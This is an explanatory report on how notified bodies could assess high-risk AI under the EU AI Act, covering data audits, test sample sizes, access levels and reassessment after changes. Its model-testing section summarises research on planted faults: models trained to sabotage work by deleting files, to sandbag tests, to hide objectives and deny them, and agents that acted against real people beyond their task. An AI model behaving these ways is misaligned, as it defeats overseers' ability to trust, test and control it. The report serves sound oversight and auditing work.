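A limit on missed tumours or false alerts is useful only if the assessor can tell from the test data whether the system stays within it. Software can have a low error rate in testing because it works well, or because the test contained easy cases, incorrect labels or patients whose scans were also in the training data. The provider's documents may look the same either way, so the assessor has to examine the data.

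### What the Act requires and what the assessor may see

The Act distinguishes three kinds of data, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Developers use training data to set the system's learnable parameters and validation data to tune it. Testing data are for an "independent evaluation" of the system before sale.

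Training, validation and testing data must all meet the same standard. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, and as accurate and complete as the provider can make them. They must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for. The provider needs suitable procedures for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for finding biases and gaps. If a system does not learn from data, only its testing data have to comply.

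A dataset with some errors can be lawful, so the assessor has to judge whether the provider could reasonably have found and corrected more of them.

Point 4.3 of Annex VII gives the notified body the right to full access to all three datasets, as far as its tasks require. This right also covers AI in regulated products. If the notified body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the European Commission's text requires it to explain specifically what was wrong with the data.

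Neither text describes how to examine a dataset. A harmonised standard should help. Davenport (2025), who leads the group writing it, outlined a draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The draft covers governance, raw data, labels and the independence of testing data. Until the standard is ready, an assessor could work through the following checks.

### Origin and legal basis

The assessor picks records at random and traces each one to its source, checking who collected it, for what purpose and with what permission. This takes a data protection lawyer and an engineer who can follow files through several rounds of copying.

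A provider can describe a dataset in good faith and still be wrong about it. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited three public collections of brain scans that dominate research on tumour-detecting software, and found that 82.9% of one collection was also in a larger one. The larger collection's description named the smaller one as a source, but papers that treated the two as separate datasets appear to have overlooked this.

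If most scans with tumours come from one source and most healthy scans from another, software can score well by recognising the source. To check one collection for this problem, Vangala and colleagues trained a simple program on file properties such as size and compression, not the images. It distinguished scans with tumours from healthy ones with 95.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the two classes), about as well as some image-recognition networks. A high score on this collection is therefore weak evidence that software recognises tumours, although the result does not prove that those networks relied on the source, because they could not see the file properties. The check takes only minutes of computing.

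### Fit with the intended use

The assessor compares the data with the conditions in which customers will use the system, such as the scanners in a hospital or the light at a stadium gate. This takes someone who knows the field. A radiologist, for instance, may notice that scans from a cancer centre show larger tumours than a screening programme would find. The documents may not mention this difference, even if they correctly list every hospital that supplied scans.

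New York City's hiring law sets no requirements for the data used in a bias audit, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that the mix of people in some published audits suggested that the data did not come from the city.

### Coverage of groups and conditions

The assessor counts the people in each relevant group in the data and compares the totals with the population the system will serve. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) made this comparison for a hiring system at Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the records.

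Overall, the agency shortlisted men and women at about the same rate, but for jobs with mid-range salaries it shortlisted women at 0.79 times the rate of men. Differences in qualifications, which the records did not include, may explain some of this gap. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, and had data from years of actual use. An assessor who examines a system before it goes on sale does not have such data.

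The assessor also needs a statistician to work out whether each group is large enough. Suppose a diagnostic system misses about 5% of true cases, and the assessor wants to know that rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of true cases is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected miss rate (0.05), d is the margin of error (0.02) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The result is 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456.2, so the assessor needs about 457 true cases. Healthy people do not count towards this number, because the system cannot miss a condition they do not have.

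Now suppose the condition affects 1% of people, and the assessor wants the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of the population. If the condition is equally common in every group, only one person in 2,000 is a true case from this group. Sampling the group deliberately makes the task far smaller:

| Where the assessor draws the sample | Records needed for about 457 true cases |
|---|---|
| The whole population | 914,000 |
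| Members of the group | 45,700 |
| Members of the group with a confirmed diagnosis | 457 |

The cheapest sample contains only cases that doctors have already found. It includes no healthy people, so it cannot measure false alarms. If the system wrongly flags about 10% of healthy people, measuring that rate with the same precision takes another 865 records from such people. The sample may also lack the subtle cases that doctors miss, which are the hardest for software to detect too.

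Testing combinations of characteristics takes still more cases, but it matters because software may work well for women and for older people but badly for older women. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, for which the assessor needs 18,280 true cases in total, even with deliberate sampling. With random sampling, if women over 70 make up a tenth of the 5% group, the assessor needs about 9.1 million records to find enough cases among them.

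Merging small groups reduces the number of groups to check but can hide a serious fault. Suppose the system misses 12 of 400 cases in one group (3%) and 11 of 57 in another (19%). Across both groups it misses 23 of 457, which is the 5% that the provider reported.

Real differences between small groups are also hard to tell from chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits with US census data. In 69.9% of the cases where a correction narrowed a gap by race or sex, results got worse among groups defined by both. But rerunning the uncorrected model with different random settings produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. An assessor should therefore ask for several runs before drawing conclusions.

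All these sample sizes are numbers of patients, not images, because an assessor learns much less from ten images of the same tumour than from images of ten different tumours. Vangala and colleagues traced 3,064 brain images to only 233 patients.

### Labelling errors

A label is the answer that a dataset treats as correct, such as "tumour". If labels are wrong, the software learns the mistakes, and the test may then count them as correct. To check the labels, the assessor has specialists relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If 20 of 200 sampled labels are wrong, the error rate for the whole dataset is probably between 6% and 14%.

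Specialists' time makes up most of the workload. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on each of 500 scans, they need 50 hours in total, or more than six assessor-days.

Error rates can be high even in published medical data. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) examined 16,577 photographs of skin diseases whose labels came from captions in two online atlases. They collected almost 500,000 yes-or-no judgements from 933 people whom a labelling company had screened for medical knowledge, and had medical experts review a sample. They classed 32% of the labels as wrong, 21% of the images as near-duplicates and 4% as off-topic. The figure for labels is the least certain, because the reviewers agreed less about labels than about the other faults and had only a photograph to judge from.

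Software can't yet replace the specialists. In a comparison of three tools for finding label errors, the best scored 58 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect tool scores 100.

Labels on ordinary photographs can also be wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed 200 labels from each of four widely used image collections and found clear errors in all four. One collection, for example, labelled some buses as trucks. For chest X-rays, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that experts check a representative sample and that publishers document any software that produced the labels. An assessor could ask a provider for the same documentation.

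### Overlap between training and test data

If the same cases appear in the training and test data, software can score well by matching them and still fail on new ones. An engineer can find identical files in seconds, but has to compare pixels to find a resized copy and usually needs patient identifiers to find different images of the same patient. The provider's written statement that it "split the data at random" doesn't rule out overlap, because a random split of images can put the same patient in both sets.

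In the largest brain-scan collection, Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical twin in the training data. Of the test images they could trace to an earlier release with patient identifiers, 95.5% showed a patient who was also in the training data. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) found no exact duplicates in that earlier release, so the duplicates were probably introduced when people combined and republished collections.

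Training and test data can also come from the same hospitals. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI that answers questions about tissue slides. In one benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients were also in its training data. Another kept the patients separate, but every hospital in its test data had also supplied training data. Slides from the same laboratory share its stains and scanner, so success on that test does not show that the software would work at a new hospital.

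Vangala and colleagues tried a common tool for finding duplicates on chest X-rays that contained none. It flagged 93% of the test images because X-rays of the same body part look alike. An assessor who trusted the tool could wrongly accuse an honest provider, so it is worth first trying it on data known to contain no duplicates.

Overlap between training and test data may not be apparent from the score. When Vangala and colleagues removed all 460 duplicated test images, average balanced accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but the remaining images still shared patients and sources with the training data. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy rose by up to 41 points when pieces of the same patient's slides were in both the training and test data.

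Faults like these have passed expert review for years. An older review that Zhang and colleagues cite found none of 415 medical imaging studies good enough for clinical use, often because of duplicated patients or poor external validation. Scientific reviewers mostly read papers and seldom examine the data, so an assessor who relied on documents would probably miss similar faults. A notified body that uses its access to the data should do better, but nobody knows how much better because none has yet used that access under the Act.

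### Missing data

Blank fields are easy to count, but a statistician has to work out whether they could change the result, because people who leave a question blank may differ from those who answer it. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% lacked the country of origin.

People missing from the dataset are harder to notice. The Barcelona agency searched for candidates on a commercial platform but kept no record of whom the search left out, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had overlooked some groups more than others.

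Audit rules can exclude some people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York does not allow auditors to infer race or sex, so anyone who did not state them is left out of that part of the analysis. Auditors are also allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Both rules prevent wrong guesses or unreliable figures, but an audit that follows them can look complete without covering the smallest groups.

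Tomar's simulations are somewhat reassuring about incomplete data. Hiding race and sex labels from the bias-correction methods changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the whole audit with complete labels did (53.8%). However, Tomar always measured the results using the full labels, which an assessor in Barcelona could not have done.

### Sensitive data

Checking whether software misses more tumours in one ethnic group requires knowing the patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law strictly limits the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health. Age and sex are not special categories, so it is easier to check for differences by age or sex.

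The 2026 amendment moved the permission to use such data for bias testing from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. According to the European Union's official text, the provider of a high-risk system may use them only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and on these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
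- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents it.
- No "other parties" receive or access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Providers can use this permission now, before their other duties begin. The amendment also extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had advised in January 2026 that such use should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

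Point 4.3 gives the notified body full access to the data, but Article 4a bans access by other parties and does not say whether a notified body counts as one. It would make sense for the right of access to prevail, since notified bodies also have a duty of confidentiality, but a cautious provider might refuse. Under the deletion rule, the provider may also have corrected the bias and deleted the data before the assessor arrives, in which case the assessor can only read the provider's account of the test.

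Standards will probably not settle this soon. Davenport said in 2025 that the group was not working on these conditions, partly because it lacked the expertise, and asked how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### Trade secrets

In Barcelona, the platform's vendor did not tell the agency or Galdón-Clavell how it matched candidates to jobs, or give them the results of any fairness tests. A notified body is in a stronger position because it can refuse the certificate. Point 4.3 contains no exception for trade secrets, but a provider can still dispute how much data the assessor needs.

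Some providers do not own their data. For example, a hospital may have supplied scans under a contract that forbids showing them to anyone else, so the provider has to renegotiate before the assessment can start. AESIA tells providers that public authorities must keep their documentation confidential, but that may not reassure a company whose assessor also examines competitors' data.

### Training data that the provider has never seen

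Suppose a company adapts another company's general-purpose model to read scans. It can show the assessor the 20,000 scans it used, but not the much larger dataset used to train the original model. Read literally, the Act's definition of training data seems to cover both.

The amended Article 25 requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The article does not expressly require the supplier to hand over its training data, and a small company has little power to insist on getting it.

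Similar duties apply if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply documentation, describe known weaknesses and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Nobody can fully check for overlap without the original training data. Zhang and colleagues left the original training stage out of their audit because developers usually do not publish the data. They also point out that the image-reading part of the models they studied stays fixed during later training. If it has learned to recognise a particular hospital's slides, later training on better data cannot remove that ability.

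### Secure access and independent test sets

The assessor could work on the provider's premises, or through a remote connection, and take away only totals. This would allow every check in this section to be run without copying any records. For sensitive data, the assessor could write the program for the checks and have the provider's authorised staff run it, which may satisfy the ban on access by others.

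But the provider still controls which files the assessor sees. It could remove the worst records beforehand, and an assessor who never handles the data would struggle to notice. A digital fingerprint of each dataset, made at the time of training and kept by someone else, would reveal later changes. Secure access also doesn't help with data the provider never had.

The assessor can instead test the system on new cases that neither the provider nor its suppliers have seen. Zhang and colleagues recommend independent test sets from several hospitals. Such testing is possible even when the training data is unknown or protected by trade secrets, because the assessor needs only the system's answers.

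Such a test set is expensive, since every group needs hundreds of true cases with reliable labels. The permission in Article 4a covers providers and users of AI, not notified bodies, so a body that collects sensitive data itself needs another legal basis, such as consent. The body also has to keep the set secret and replace cases from time to time, or providers may tune their systems to it.

Even new data may not be independent of the training data. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software for finding overlap, reports more than 21,000 near-identical pairs of samples in public gene-activity data, some of them probably from patients who took part in several studies. Assigning each study entirely to either the training or the test data did not keep these pairs apart.

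Testing on an independent dataset also does not show whether the provider obtained its training data lawfully, and it may not explain why the system performs badly for one group. Article 10 sets requirements for the training data themselves, so assessors still need to examine them even when the test results are good.

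## Testing the model

Good data do not guarantee a good model, so the assessor also has to find out how the system behaves. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the assessor starts from the provider's own tests.

### When the assessor can go beyond the provider's tests

Suppose the company that sells the stadium face-recognition software has tested it only in daylight, although many matches take place in the evening. Under point 4.4 of the European Commission's text, the notified body could tell the company to repeat the tests under floodlights, and would have to run its own if the company's tests did not satisfy it. Point 4.5 allows access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters (the numbers the software learned in training), but only when all other reasonable means have failed. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

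Under the European Union's amended Article 43, both points also cover AI in regulated products, so the assessor of the tumour software has the same options.

A notified body must run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, and it alone decides whether it is satisfied. A body that competes on price has a reason to be satisfied easily. Running its own tests also requires data, preferably not supplied by the provider. Team-NB expected in 2025 that its members might need independent datasets for additional testing of medical AI.

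Requests for the parameters could lead to long disputes. Annex VII does not define "reasonable means", so a provider could answer each request by proposing another test. Some providers could not grant access to the parameters. A company that builds its scan-reading software on another firm's general-purpose model may only be able to send that model inputs and receive its answers. The two firms must agree in writing on technical access, but the amended Article 25 does not mention parameters.

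### How many tests show that a failure is rare

Suppose the criteria allow a system to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor works out which failure rate would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small failure rates, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A provider that reports 300 clean tests has shown only that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

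The assessor needs 3,000 tests for each set of conditions, because software that works in daylight may fail in rain, under floodlights or with a different camera. Covering 20 separate conditions therefore takes 60,000 tests. Even then, software whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing in each condition, so the assessor could easily miss a fault in one of the 20. Being 95% confident about all 20 together takes about 6,000 tests per condition, or 120,000 in total.

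Good systems often fail such a strict test too:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A system that is twice as good as the criteria require would fail the assessment almost four times out of five. The assessor can allow one failed test instead of none, but then needs about 4,750 tests for the same confidence.

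The stadium software flags 0.04% of innocent visitors, so a large test will almost certainly produce some false alarms. If the test measures that same rate, the assessor needs about 140,000 innocent visitors to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the 0.05% limit. That is three and a half full stadiums, with each season-ticket holder counted only once.

Computers can run tens of thousands of tests quickly if the right answers are known in advance. If an expert has to judge each answer and spends one minute on it, 60,000 tests take 1,000 hours, or 125 assessor-days. An assessor would normally have to concentrate on the conditions where a failure would do the most harm and accept weaker evidence for the others.

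### Why the tests have to resemble real use

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. If they are not, 3,000 tests without a failure may show very little.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained three versions of the company's Claude model to sabotage its internal work, for instance by deleting files. All three sometimes did so blatantly on internal coding tasks. On ordinary users' coding tasks, the two versions trained on subtler sabotage did so in less than 1% of responses, and on a more general set of coding tasks the rates were close to zero. An assessor who used only general coding tasks could have run thousands of tests and wrongly concluded that the models were safe to use inside the company.

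Some systems behave differently because they are being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel software did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of the most capable AI models can do this too. Faults that a test misses may be harder to catch later, because several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

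The best remedy for the stadium software is to test it at a real gate on a match day, with the stadium's own cameras. The assessor could let the software run without showing its alerts to the guards, so that mistakes harm nobody. This takes longer than a laboratory test and requires the stadium's cooperation and a legal basis for scanning visitors.

### What each level of access can reveal

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what auditors can do with different kinds of access. The table applies their categories to the tumour software:

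| Access | What the assessor can do | What this might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, data and training records ("outside-the-box") | Check how the provider built and tested the software | A fault that the provider found but never corrected |
| Queries only ("black-box") | Submit new scans and compare the answers with the correct ones | Missed tumours on a scanner the provider never tested |
| Queries plus some internal information ("grey-box") | See, for example, how likely the software considers each answer | Wrong answers given with great confidence |
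| The whole model ("white-box") | Calculate which small change to a scan causes an error, study the model's internal activity, or retrain it | A hidden response to a mark that one hospital prints on its scans |

Documents take the least effort to obtain, but they contain only what the provider recorded. Queries give direct evidence about the system, although the assessor has to think of the right inputs.

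Casper and colleagues consider it a serious weakness when testers can only send queries to a system. The system can receive so many different inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss an unusual trigger. They also cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows what the tests contain can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to the whole model can search for failures mathematically, which is more efficient than trying inputs one by one.

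Providers fear that an assessor who has the model's parameters could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the auditor run any test on the model without being able to copy it. This would probably satisfy point 4.5, which gives the notified body a right of access but does not mention a copy.

Their paper shows that deeper access lets auditors use more techniques. It does not measure how many more faults auditors find with them, but later experiments have tried to.

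### Experiments with planted faults

In these experiments, one group of researchers plants a fault in a language model, and another group searches for it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which had less access, did not. This is only weak evidence that deeper access helps, because a single team might have failed for other reasons.

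Auditors did much worse in a harder experiment. Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. They gave some of the models odd but innocent habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

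The auditors, also a team of three or four, had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. They judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones of sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also retrain the models. Retraining exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly.

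The total is 240 hours, or 30 assessor-days, not counting the time the auditors spent preparing their methods. A notified body that worked at this level would have refused certificates to honest providers. However, the test was deliberately difficult because the people who built the models were trying to defeat the auditors, which most providers do not aim to do.

Treutlein and colleagues had much more success detecting their saboteurs. An AI auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each of five models, of which three were saboteurs and two were harmless. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and correctly identified which models were saboteurs.

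The automated auditor's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these did not stand out in the averages because all five models showed some odd behaviour. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Assessors could divide the work in the same way, with software producing the tests and a person reading the worst results.

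The researcher does similar audits at Anthropic and already knew its models and tools, so a notified body would probably need more than two hours. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result does not show that the same audit would catch a model that hides its faults well.

### How well automated auditors work

Automated auditors can repeat an experiment as often as researchers want, while human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat it once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, reports that one automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours.

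Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit these behaviours when asked. An automated auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses after each investigation, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

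With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write many different opening texts for the tested model to continue. It needed only queries to the tested model. Tools that examined the inside of the model did less well, and one reduced success to 22.3% because it made models produce confessions to faults they did not have.

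Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts with the easiest models and 22.2% with the hardest. No tool worked much better than ordinary conversation on the hardest models. A certificate based on such an audit would give little assurance if the provider's model resembled the hardest ones, and the assessor would not know whether it did.

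The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so today's best models would probably find more. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because a notified body that reported ten possible faults to a provider would need many more assessor-days to find out which one, if any, was real.

### Whether deeper access helps

These results suggest that access to a model's parameters does not always help an assessor find more. *Pando* (2026) helps explain why by comparing models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every method that examined its internals. Internal methods helped only if they could isolate the information the decision depended on.

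The best evidence for deeper access comes from retraining. The auditors in the sandbagging experiment did not find the model they had missed until they could retrain it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested another retraining method on seven models from AuditBench, and it worked on all of them. The researchers had excluded six others whose planted behaviour did not show clearly enough, so the method may do worse on subtle faults.

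A notified body might not need point 4.5 to use retraining. Under point 4.4, it can require the provider to carry out further tests, which could include retraining a copy of the model and reporting the results. The parameters would then stay with the provider. The notified body would have to supervise the test closely, because the provider could otherwise use a different model.

All these experiments are limited by their use of artificial faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted faults also help to find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find, because the extra training changes only a small part of the model.

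By contrast, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault can damage a model's general abilities, and that a common tool for reading the model's internal activity then works less well. They also built medical models with planted biases, such as diagnosing women too readily with rheumatoid arthritis, and the auditor's success again depended partly on how they had trained the models. Experiments with planted faults can therefore show which methods are promising, but not what share of real faults a notified body would catch.

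### Whether anyone can assess an opaque model

A modern AI model can have billions of parameters, and even its developers cannot fully explain how these parameters produce a particular answer. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot show how a system will respond to inputs nobody has tried, and that explanations based only on queries are often unreliable. They do not argue that proper assessment is impossible.

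*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly without knowing how it works inside, and that the answers are concrete evidence of how that particular system behaves. The paper therefore treats query access as the minimum for any useful audit, but leaves open when auditors need more.

Queries can even reveal a bias that nobody can explain. To check their medical models, Wang and colleagues used pairs of cases that differed in only one detail, such as the patient's sex. If changing only "man" to "woman" changes the diagnosis, the patient's sex has affected it. An assessor could do the same with thousands of cases. But somebody has to think of testing for sex, and a bias that depends on an unexpected detail would remain hidden.

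How much this matters depends on the type of system. The list of codes that limits what a notified body may assess separates ordinary machine learning from generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models, and the two are very different to test:

| | Narrow classifier, such as the stadium software | System based on a general-purpose model, such as a medical assistant that answers questions |
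|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One kind, such as faces at a gate | Almost any text, and often images |
| Outputs | A short list, such as "match" or "no match" | Free text, or actions if the system can use other software |
| Correct answer | Usually known in advance | Often needs an expert's judgement |
| Operating conditions | The assessor can list most of them | Nobody can list them all |
| Main use of internal access | Finding small changes to an image that fool the software | Finding behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger |

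For a narrow classifier, the reply is convincing. An assessor can count the stadium software's mistakes in each kind of light without knowing how it recognises a face. Deliberate attacks are an exception. A banned fan might wear patterned glasses designed to fool the software, and an assessor can search for such patterns much more efficiently with access to the whole model than by querying it alone.

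The argument from opacity is stronger for the medical assistant. One of the planted behaviours in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to researchers from one company and to treat everyone else normally. The automated auditor rarely found this through ordinary conversation, because it had no reason to pretend to work at that company. A medical assistant could have a similar fault that affects only patients who mention a certain drug, and 60,000 tests might not include that drug.

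A provider can make a system built on a general-purpose model easier to assess by restricting what it does. If the system accepts only chest scans and answers only "tumour", "no tumour" or "unclear", an assessor can test it almost like a narrow classifier. The certificate should then cover only the restricted version. Without such restrictions, an assessor can still measure how often the system fails in common situations, but should not claim to have ruled out rare failures.

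### What outside testers of frontier models have reported

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, do not themselves need a certificate from a notified body. But outsiders have tested some of them before release, and that experience shows how practical such testing is.

Several staff at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests these models, co-wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* in early 2024. The paper reported that, as far as was publicly known, developers had given outside auditors only query access and limited documentation, such as short descriptions of the model. Developers gave this access voluntarily, so auditors, unlike notified bodies, had no right to more.

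Testers also have limited time. Taylor and colleagues set deadlines in their experiment to imitate the time pressure of real testing. Many of them are from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. Even with 160 person-hours, the auditors in the experiment were mostly wrong. More time might have helped, but their main problem was that they could not tell odd behaviour from sandbagging.

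Testing can also be dangerous when the system can act by itself. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Several of its teams worked on this with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute could not resume most testing until around the start of October.

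A notified body can assess face recognition or tumour software without a secure test environment or people to watch it, because the software only returns an answer. To assess AI agents, it would need both. Few certification companies are likely to have either, and even a government institute with specialist teams had to stop work for weeks.

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge during development. A test before sale can't prevent harm that a model has already caused inside the company building it.

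## Reassessing systems that change

A certificate describes the system that the notified body examined, but providers keep changing AI software after they sell it. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that has passed an assessment needs another assessment after a substantial modification, even if only an existing customer will use the modified system.

### What counts as a substantial modification

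According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, a change is legally substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either alters the system's intended purpose or affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements.

The word "affects" causes most of the difficulty because, read literally, it could include improvements. Older EU product rules are based on risk instead. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to these rules, a change is roughly substantial if it creates a hazard or raises a risk that the original assessment did not cover. The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. In a new assessment, manufacturers can also reuse earlier tests for anything the change does not affect.

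Planned changes do not require reassessment. Article 43(4) expressly exempts them for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider "pre-determined" the changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Planned updates to software that otherwise stays fixed are also exempt, because the definition of a substantial modification covers only unplanned changes.

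Point 4.7 of Annex VII requires the provider of the stadium face-recognition software to report any intended change that could affect compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate, which takes less work. But the provider decides which changes to report, and the provider of a hiring tool under internal control decides alone whether a change requires a new assessment. Point 4.7 is also missing from the list of Annex VII provisions that the European Union's amended Article 43 applies to AI in products, so notified bodies will have to handle changes to such AI mainly under each product law.

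The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the documents it plans to publish. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, assessors can borrow from neighbouring fields such as medical devices, where EU guidance includes a flowchart and examples of significant and minor software changes.

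### One face-recognition system through a year

Suppose the stadium company receives its certificate in January 2028. The system may still flag at most 0.05% of innocent visitors and miss at most 20% of banned fans, and no group's false alert rate may be more than double the overall rate. The certified version flags 0.04% of innocent visitors and misses 15% of banned fans. It flags 0.075% of innocent older women with dark skin, just under double the overall rate.

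The company then makes five changes that it had not planned in the first assessment:

| Change | New assessment? | Where two assessors could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| February: security patch for the log-in page | No | Whether the patch also alters how the software processes images |
| April: lower threshold for raising an alert | No, a supplement should be enough | Whether the overall error rates are sufficient evidence |
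| June: retraining on images from evening matches | Yes | Whether a limit matters if no group is worse off |
| September: replacement of the underlying model | Yes | How much of the old file remains valid |
| November: sales to music festivals | Probably | Whether a festival is a new purpose or only a new place |

The patch is the easiest case. An engineer can run the same stored images through the old and new versions, and if every score is identical, the patch has not changed recognition. Cybersecurity is one of the Act's requirements, so an assessor who reads the Act very literally could still argue that the patch affects compliance. That reading would discourage quick repairs. The Commission's draft guidance on a separate cybersecurity law, the Cyber Resilience Act, instead focuses on whether an update brings new or greater risks.

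With the lower threshold, the software flags 0.048% of innocent visitors and misses 11% of banned fans. Both figures are within the limits, so one assessor might stop there, while another would ask for the results by group, because a lower threshold can increase false alerts faster for some people than for others. An assessor could check this in a few hours by rerunning the existing test images. If the notified body had tested a range of thresholds at the start, the company could have changed the threshold within that range without asking.

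The stadium operator might itself change the threshold. In a similar example from CERRE, a personnel department lowers the cut-off for a shortlist in the software's settings. This may change the risk even though the code stays the same. If the operator's change is substantial, the operator becomes the provider and is responsible for the new assessment. CERRE notes that the Act does not seem to require the operator to tell the original company, which may therefore never find out.

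After retraining, the software flags only 0.035% of innocent visitors overall, but still flags 0.075% of older women with dark skin. Their rate has gone from 1.9 to 2.1 times the overall rate, so the software now breaks the third limit because it has improved for other people. An assessor following the Blue Guide's approach could say that no risk has risen. But the change has affected compliance under the AI Act's definition, and the company needs to improve the results for this group before the software can pass.

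Replacing the underlying model almost always calls for a new assessment, because the old tests were run on a model that is no longer in the product and the notified body has not seen the new training data. Parts of the file, such as the instructions for guards, may still be valid. CERRE thinks the need for a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one anticipated the replacement. A plan could specify the tests that a new model must pass, but nobody can list the faults of a model that does not exist yet.

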